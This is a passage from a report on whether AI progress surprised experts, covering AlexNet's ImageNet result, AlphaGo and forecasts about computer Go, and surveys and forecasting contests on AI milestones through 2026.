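| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
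| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

The contest's winners in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed image features into support vector machines. In 2012 the runner-up to AlexNet, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

ResNet was the first winner with a lower error rate than a trained person, who gets about 5% wrong on the same task. That human figure comes mainly from one man, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500.

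### What AlexNet combined

Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet with Sutskever and Hinton, and little in it was new. Bengio and colleagues describe it as basically the kind of convolutional network LeCun's group had been developing for many years. Understanding AI compares it with a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights.

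Krizhevsky needed far more labelled pictures than anyone had in 1998 to set a thousand times as many weights, and ImageNet supplied them. He also needed much more computing power, which he got from two graphics cards that trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could. Nvidia had made such cards usable for general calculation only in 2006, and investors disliked the expense.

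AlexNet also used dropout, a recent technique that switched off a random selection of units at each training step. No unit could then depend on a few particular others, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

A reader of Understanding AI concludes that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the parts of AlexNet worked only in combination. This is a fair defence of the researchers who gave up on neural networks for photographs in the 1990s, but it is less convincing for those who ignored them in 2011, when labelled pictures and fast graphics cards were available and networks had already done well in speech recognition.

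### How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend

The research group AI Impacts studies sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's gain in years of earlier progress. The winning entry's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012. At the 2011 pace, the 2012 drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet came about three years early.

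How early AlexNet was depends on the measure, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. One alternative is to count how many photographs a program labels for each mistake. The winners averaged 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. On this measure the 2012 gain was nearly seven times that of 2011, which makes AlexNet about six years early. If we assume instead that the old methods would have removed the same share of errors every year, it was about four years early. AI Impacts reserves its main list for jumps of more than ten years. AlexNet was a small jump compared with the ten events reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a wider study of 37 trends. Each of those events brought more than a century of progress at once.

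But these estimates depend on a single year of progress, from 2010 to 2011, when the organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories. The old methods then gained nothing in 2012. Spread over both years, their 2.4-point gain comes to 1.2 points a year, and at that rate they would have needed almost eight more years to reach 16.4%. If we measure progress by photographs per mistake instead, they would have needed more than 13. Any estimate from three to 13 years is defensible, so we cannot tell from the contest scores alone how early AlexNet was.

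Bengio and colleagues write that AlexNet, the 2012 network, almost halved the error rate. The fall was 36%, so this description is generous, although a version that Krizhevsky's team trained on extra photographs made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up. The winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet had, which made it harder to attribute AlexNet's result to luck.

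### What people expected of computer vision

Almost nobody wrote down a forecast for the 2012 contest, but Karpathy, then a student and later a founding member of OpenAI, recorded a related one. In April 2011 he sorted some tiny photographs by hand to see how hard the task was for programs. He thought programs would struggle to exceed 80% accuracy and might eventually reach 85% to 90%. By 2015 the best program had reached 95%, making at most half the mistakes he had expected, and he added a note that his prediction was "way off".

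Karpathy's better-known post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), is much gloomier. It discusses a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, standing behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. To see why this is funny, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections, know how a scale works, and realise that the man cannot see the foot. The viewer also has to guess that the man will be embarrassed by the reading and that the onlookers are enjoying this. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task, and concluded that "we are very, very far".

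Karpathy published the post on 22 October 2012, the same month in which Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence. The post therefore shows what he thought was still missing after the contest, rather than what he had expected of it. In March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 explaining a visual joke, a photograph of a phone with an old-fashioned monitor plug in its charging port. Whether ten years counts as "very, very far" is debatable, but Karpathy was more clearly wrong about what such a system would need. He doubted that much more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world, neither of which GPT-4 had.

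The behaviour of other vision researchers is better evidence of surprise than their later memories. The contest drew 21 teams in total over its first three years, then 24 in 2013 alone, the vast majority of them using deep convolutional networks. Researchers who saw the change coming would usually have switched sooner. After 2011, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was a lost bet, and she recalls that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". In Florence, LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called the result a turning point, adding "This is proof".

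AlexNet's method surprised most vision researchers, but not the early advocates of deep learning. LeCun had predicted that learned features would beat hand-designed ones, and Sutskever already believed that a large network could do what people do at a glance. Money explains very little of AlexNet's lead over its rivals, since it used two consumer graphics cards and every team had the same photographs. AlexNet came earlier than the trend suggested, but there was hardly any trend to judge by and no dated forecast to compare it with.

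### Ranks, stones and ratings

Go has a much longer record. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateurs begin with kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu, and continue with dan grades, which count up from 1 dan. Professionals have separate grades from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each amateur grade is worth about one stone. Professional grades are much closer together. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on the site computer-go.info, counts each one as a third of a stone and treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur.

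Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should win with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 230 points gives a 79% chance of winning, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) treats that lead as roughly one amateur dan grade.

Chess programs beat people by looking many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula. This works badly in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position either. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

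In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom got around both problems with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game to the end many times with partly random moves, counts who wins, and spends more of its time on the moves that win most often. Progress resumed quickly. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that in 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. By 2010 programs were beating professionals with seven stones, and in March 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with four stones. Progress then stalled, and in March 2014 Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, also needed four stones to beat a 9-dan professional.

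### How AlphaGo joined networks to search

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Coulom's tree search but guided it with deep networks. Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer "policy network" to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from another group.

The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and used reinforcement learning to make the winning side's moves more likely. Without looking ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games before every move.

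The last component, the "value network", estimates from a position alone who is going to win. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them because neighbouring positions in a game look almost the same and share one result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had AlphaGo's networks play 30 million games against themselves and trained the value network on a single position from each. This fixed the problem, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

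During a game, AlphaGo explores a tree of possible moves. At each point it chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have equal results so far, and the network gives them probabilities of 60% and 10%. After five tries of the 60% move, its bonus has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, the same as that of the untried 10% move, so the search soon examines the 10% move too.

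When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game, and uses the average to update its estimate of each move that led there. When the search ends, it plays the move it has explored most. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

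### The evidence that it came as a surprise

Coulom's estimate deserves the most weight, because he made it beforehand and knew the subject better than almost anyone. In May 2014 he told *Wired* that a program might need ten years to beat the best players without a handicap, though he did not like making predictions. Lee lost 22 months later. If the yearly chance of such a win was constant, the probability of one that soon was about 12%, as calculated earlier.

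The experts look much worse in a show of hands from June 2012. The Association for Computing Machinery was celebrating the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and some 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. During a panel, somebody asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, a co-inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, replied that chess programmers had predicted around 1980 when a computer would beat the world champion, and that everyone except him had been far too optimistic. The moderator then asked people to raise their hands as he counted down in steps of ten years. Only one man chose "less than ten years", and the audience laughed.

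The poll is hard to interpret, however. When the moderator said "90 years", he probably meant "within 90 years", but some people seem to have heard "about 90 years from now". Someone who expected it in eight years might have raised a hand at ten and lowered it when the moderator asked for less. Many people never raised a hand. Counting down from a high number also tends to produce high answers, and Thompson had just warned against optimism. He had guessed 2011 for chess, 14 years too late. The audience was still too pessimistic, but few of them worked on Go, so the poll mainly shows what distinguished computer scientists thought about a field outside their own.

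Other expressions of surprise came only after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) that "we did not expect this to happen so soon". Go programmers were especially frank in their replies when Aja Huang of DeepMind announced the result on their mailing list, in a post titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). Ingo Althöfer, who had advised a colleague a year earlier against making deep networks a central topic of a research proposal, called that advice the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life.

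Before AlphaGo's match with Lee, some programmers again made predictions that proved wrong. One specialist who had read the paper wrote on the list that he would bet on Lee "any time" if somebody explained the weaknesses of computers to Lee, because AlphaGo did not seem to have solved the old problem of reading out long, complicated fights.

### Forecasts that came closer

*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, appeared the day before the match with Lee and collects the evidence on the other side. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years, which was about a year too early. In January 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling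 said five years at most. Brundage published this estimate only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast in print, but he and others had also objected on Twitter to Coulom's pessimism before the announcement.

A forecast like Yamashita's required only simple extrapolation. In June 2012 Zen was ranked 5 dan on KGS, four stones below the best professionals if they are equivalent to 9 dan. Programs had been improving by about one stone a year, and at that rate Zen would have caught up around 2016.

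That rate may be slightly too high. According to computer-go.info, the leading program was about 6 kyu at the end of 1997, ten grades below Zen's level in 2012, which gives a rate of 0.7 stones a year and a date of 2018. Rating systems differ by a stone or two, which could move either date by a couple of years, but no reasonable version of the calculation gives 2030.

Coulom's guess of ten years was reasonable if he expected progress to stay as slow as it had been. By 2014, programs had needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals for two years. Brundage confirms that the trend had slowed, though he notes another burst of progress just before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which used neural networks, had risen two or three grades in a few months to a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen that also used them briefly reached 7 dan.

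The claim that experts expected Go to take another decade is therefore poorly supported. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought even a win over a professional was "at least a decade away", but Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask the experts. The estimate sometimes grew in later accounts, as when den Hengst wrote, about three years after the match, that most experts had thought it a couple of decades away. In March 2026, Hassabis still described AlphaGo's victory as coming "a decade before many experts thought possible". *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, likewise states that experts expected it to take at least ten more years. None of these sources cites a survey, and the best-documented guess behind such claims is still Coulom's.

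### Adjusting for hardware, data and people

Brundage argues that AlphaGo's strength partly reflects the resources DeepMind put into it. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while he could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling progress in AI*, had already proposed adjusting for hardware and human effort a month before DeepMind's announcement, so he did not devise the objection to explain AlphaGo away.

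Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which allows a rough adjustment for hardware. The table gives rounded ratings and converts each lead over Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program at the time, into stones at 230 rating points per stone.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | 0 | 1,930 | – |
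| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,180 | 1.1 stones |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,740 | 3.5 stones |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 stones |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 stones |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,170 | 5.4 stones |

Handicap games support these figures. With eight GPUs, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the time. By computer-go.info's rule, a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones and a 77% win rate about one more, which puts AlphaGo about four and a half stones ahead.

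If Go programs improve by one stone a year, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about five years ahead of Crazy Stone. On similar hardware, with a single GPU, AlphaGo was only about one year ahead. Brundage concludes that much of the apparent leap came from hardware, and that it is unclear how much better AlphaGo was on equal hardware.

But the table is also evidence against him, because most of AlphaGo's lead did not depend on its enormous cluster. With one GPU, AlphaGo's 40 parallel searches had to wait for the same chip to run the networks, which probably explains why that version looks so close to its rivals. Adding a second GPU, a modest expense, raised its lead to three and a half stones. Going from eight GPUs to 280 added only about one more stone. Facebook's darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs and was still only 5 dan, while AlphaGo with eight was about as strong as Fan Hui, a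 professional.

Testing AlphaGo on equal hardware is also harsh, because the old trend of one stone a year included gains from faster computers. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace estimated in 2013 that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware to progress in fields including chess and Go. If so, hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress too.

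Computing power mattered more in training. Petr Baudiš, who wrote Pachi, said on the mailing list that the value network alone needed 30 million games and the equivalent of 50 GPUs running for a week, which would be hard for a programmer working alone. He thought the huge computing resources explained much of AlphaGo's success. He added that this was not a criticism, since anyone who had tried to run the older methods on a cluster knew how hard it was to make extra hardware useful.

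DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo. Facebook had one or two on its own Go program, and a single programmer had written Zen. Brundage compares DeepMind's effort to IBM's on Deep Blue. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times as powerful, for 7,500 times the computing power.

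Brundage's last adjustment was for data, since he could not tell how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind showed that the human games were not necessary. Its new program, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips.

In November 2016 a new version of Zen, a Go program developed outside DeepMind, played three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, and won one. computer-go.info lists its hardware as a single machine with two processors and four graphics cards. Cho was 60 and past his best, and Zen's developers had a corporate sponsor by then. But less than three years earlier the best programs had needed a four-stone handicap against such players. Once DeepMind had published its method, a small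 team could close most of the gap with a single machine.

### The date, the method and the investment in Go

The date of AlphaGo's win over Lee was only mildly surprising. It was within about two years of the date implied by the long-run trend, and well within Bowling's limit. It came eight years earlier than Coulom guessed, but he was extrapolating from a period of slow progress.

The method surprised Go programmers far more. In *Go-bot, go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto still looked to random sampling to master the game. One participant on the mailing list wrote that the value network "does what computer go failed at for over 20 years". Some people had already identified what was missing. Den Hengst quotes a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, which explained that Go programs needed a way to judge positions both accurately and quickly, and that nobody knew how to make a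 program learn one. The promising work it cited used much simpler models than deep networks.

Almost no forecast allowed for the investment. Yamashita extrapolated a trend that came from the work of individuals and small teams. Brundage reports that, according to Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, experts at a meeting roughly a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. They were right, but a forecaster would also have had to guess that a company would pay for one.

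Few of the people who were surprised by AlphaGo had been early advocates of deep learning. Sutskever was an early advocate, and he helped to build AlphaGo. In December 2014, he claimed that a network could do whatever a person does in a fraction of a second. Strong players see good moves at a glance, so Go was a natural test of his argument. That same month, he and three colleagues published a network that predicted 55% of expert Go moves, and 15 months later AlphaGo beat Lee.

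## Surveys of researchers and forecasting contests

Nobody systematically surveyed Go experts about their expectations before AlphaGo won. But seven weeks after its match with Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when AI would reach many other milestones. Grace's team has repeated the survey twice, and other groups have run forecasting contests and standing panels. The results show how far progress since 2016 has surprised the field in general, but much less about the early advocates, because half of the 2016 respondents had worked in the field for six years or less.

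### The 2016 survey and its successors

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015. They received 352 replies (21%). They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to answer. Those who did not reply had somewhat longer careers, averaging 11 years compared with 9, but otherwise looked similar to those who did.

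The team described 32 milestones and showed each to between 24 and 52 people. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success within fixed periods, such as ten years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the date when the average reached 50%.

The team also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected this in 30 years, and those with one from North America in 74.

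The later rounds used nearly the same questions. The table's last two columns give the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six conferences and journals instead of two. The 2019 results also differed little from those of 2016. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers a similar question in late 2019 and got a date of 2060. People who had already answered in 2016 changed their date from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them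 for the change to be statistically significant.

The main date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the original 32 milestones moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

### Scott Alexander's scores

In Asterisk in June 2023, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened. He judged the 2016 panel to be unbiased because six milestones had come before the median date and six had come after it or were overdue. The panel had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he thought exactly right. Only one result fell outside the panel's 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been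 almost sure it would do by then.

Alexander's count has some errors. His table contains seven late or overdue milestones, or eight if a half-year delay counts. A second table in the same article marks two of the six early milestones as not yet achieved. On the least favourable count, four milestones came early and eight were late or overdue, so the 2016 panel may have been slightly too optimistic about the first seven years.

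The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine of its milestones had happened by June 2023, all before the panel's median forecast dates. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this in 2027. Alexander allows that respondents may have assumed nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain the panel's forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

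### Why the 2022 forecasts could not yet be late

The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. In June 2023, therefore, some milestones could have arrived early, but none could be late. This would be true even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated panel had given each of 30 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2023, about three should have arrived by then, all before their median dates.

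A fair test compares the number of events the stated probabilities implied with the number that occurred. By Alexander's count, 29 of the 32 milestones were still unmet when the researchers answered in 2022. Six of these were met in the following ten months. Suppose the milestones were independent. If each had a 5% chance of being met in that time, the expected number was 29 × 0.05, or about 1.5, and the chance of six or more was about 0.3%. If each had a 10% chance, the expected number was 2.9, and the chance of six or more was about 6%.

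But five of the six arrived with ChatGPT, so they were closer to one surprise than to five. The 2022 panel probably underestimated the pace of progress, but a score of nine to nil greatly exaggerates the evidence for this.

### How the wording changed the answers

In the 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every occupation were 77 years later than their forecasts for every task, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Respondents had answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all of them, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem more distant. In 2023 the gap was still 69 years.

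The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents put machines that outperform humans at every task 17 years away when they named the year for a 50% chance, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they average the two. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics, where AI advanced fastest over the next three years.

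Many respondents seem to have answered in round numbers of years. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 medians from the 2016 survey fall in 2026, exactly ten years later. Of the medians from the 2022 survey, 16 fall in 2027 and six in 2032, five and ten years later.

The predicted date for the typical milestone also moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. If people always say that a moderately hard task will take about six years, and it happens in 2023, those asked in 2016 will look far more accurate than those asked in 2022. Alexander suggests that this may explain why the 2016 panel seemed so much better than the 2022 panel. The 2016 panel's good score is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it appears.

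### The milestones due in 2026

The 15 median forecasts that fell in 2026 allow a better test because that year is nearly over. The table averages the two question forms, as Grace's team did in its paper, which spreads the same 15 milestones from about 8 to 15 years after the survey. The first six verdicts are Alexander's from 2023, and the rest are rougher judgements.

| Milestone | Average forecast (years from 2016) | Status in December 2026 |
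|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | Met in 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | Met in 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | Met in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 9.8 | Met in 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10.0 | Met in 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 10.2 | Met in 2022 |
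| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 | Probably met in 2020 |
| Read text aloud as well as a voice actor | 9.0 | Probably met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | Probably met in 2026 |
| Learn to translate a spoken language from subtitled films | 10.0 | Unclear |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | Unclear |
| Compose a song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift | 10.8 | Unclear |
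| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 14.8 | Unclear |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | 12.4 | Probably not met |
| Assemble any Lego set | 8.4 | Probably not met |

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test. Alexander did not count this, and the test leaves out many other Atari games. Synthetic voices now fool most listeners, but the milestone specified an expert listener. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. At that pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance on the road.

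Most of the unclear cases have not been properly tested. An AI-generated song topped a Billboard chart of country downloads in November 2025, but topping that chart takes far fewer sales than reaching the main Top 40. Programs can recover the equations of simple simulated worlds from data, but the milestone requires an AI that explores a world for itself.

If a calibrated panel gave each of the 15 milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2026, seven or eight should have happened. At least nine seem to have happened, and perhaps 13. If the events were independent, there would be a 30% chance of nine or more and only a 0.4% chance of 13 or more. The 2016 panel's forecasts for these milestones were therefore somewhere between about right and too slow, depending largely on how strictly one reads the milestones.

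### The two dates for mathematics

The 2016 panel made its largest errors about mathematics. Its median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, was 2051. In November 2025, about 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90.

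The median forecast for AI proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals was 2066. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 40 years before that date. The full milestone was harder, because it required AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself. The most famous results of 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had already posed, and some involved human guidance. But if AI met the full milestone in 2036, it would still be 30 years early.

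In 2022, researchers corrected part of this error by moving the Putnam date to 2027 and the theorem date to 2037. In 2023, Grace's team added a related milestone, the solution of a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050, but it took three.

### Forecasting test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four standard tests in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting company Hypermind, competing for $5,000 per test. Unlike surveys, the contest paid for accurate forecasts, and its use of test scores avoided arguments over whether a milestone had been reached.

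MATH is the set of competition problems mentioned earlier, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level. The other two tests measured how well a system recognises actions in videos and how well it recognises images subtly altered to fool it.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
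| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results lay outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that too optimistic. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so low prizes or unskilled participants cannot fully explain the error.

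The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model trained further on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. The forecasters' main mistake was to assign almost no probability to a sudden jump. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on another language test had once risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

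Forecasts for the following year were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast. His MMLU forecast was slightly too low. Forecasts on the website Metaculus were about as accurate as his on the two tests, while Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. He had previously thought AI experts were worse at forecasting AI progress than general forecasters, but now suspected that he had been comparing experts' casual hallway remarks with forecasters' careful numerical predictions.

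### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to four AI results, as described earlier in this report. The AI experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four, but they also thought each result unlikely.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
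|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' error was twice as large.

Superforecasters and experts were both far too optimistic about two green technologies, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

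Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the institute found no clear evidence that even the combined forecasts beat the program.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Most had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. They were much more bullish than Grace's respondents, with half expecting machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

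| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
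| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by nearly half. The organisers gave them a starting figure that was several months old. If they had started from the later figure of $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple in a year, which was at the high end of what they expected, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

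The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of experts and superforecasters in June 2025. Respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each questionnaire, compared with 12 minutes for Grace's first survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 30% and 81%.

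OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes question about a year later. If the chance was the same every year, the median expert's forecast of 60% over 15 years implies only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. The result was therefore a large surprise for the median expert, but much less surprising for the most optimistic tenth, who put the chance by 2040 at 95% or more.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% correct in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, however, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Several earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three.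 The five-year forecasting error looks less dramatic given that GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than all previous models combined.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. A simple extrapolation from 1.5 hours would have predicted about six by the end of December, if the horizon doubled every four months, as 80,000 Hours reports for tasks of this kind.

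These experts nevertheless expected AGI much later than the AI Digest group expected human-level machines. They saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, their median date for that agreement was 2050. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human. The forecast date is for when the panel would recognise AGI rather than when it would arrive.

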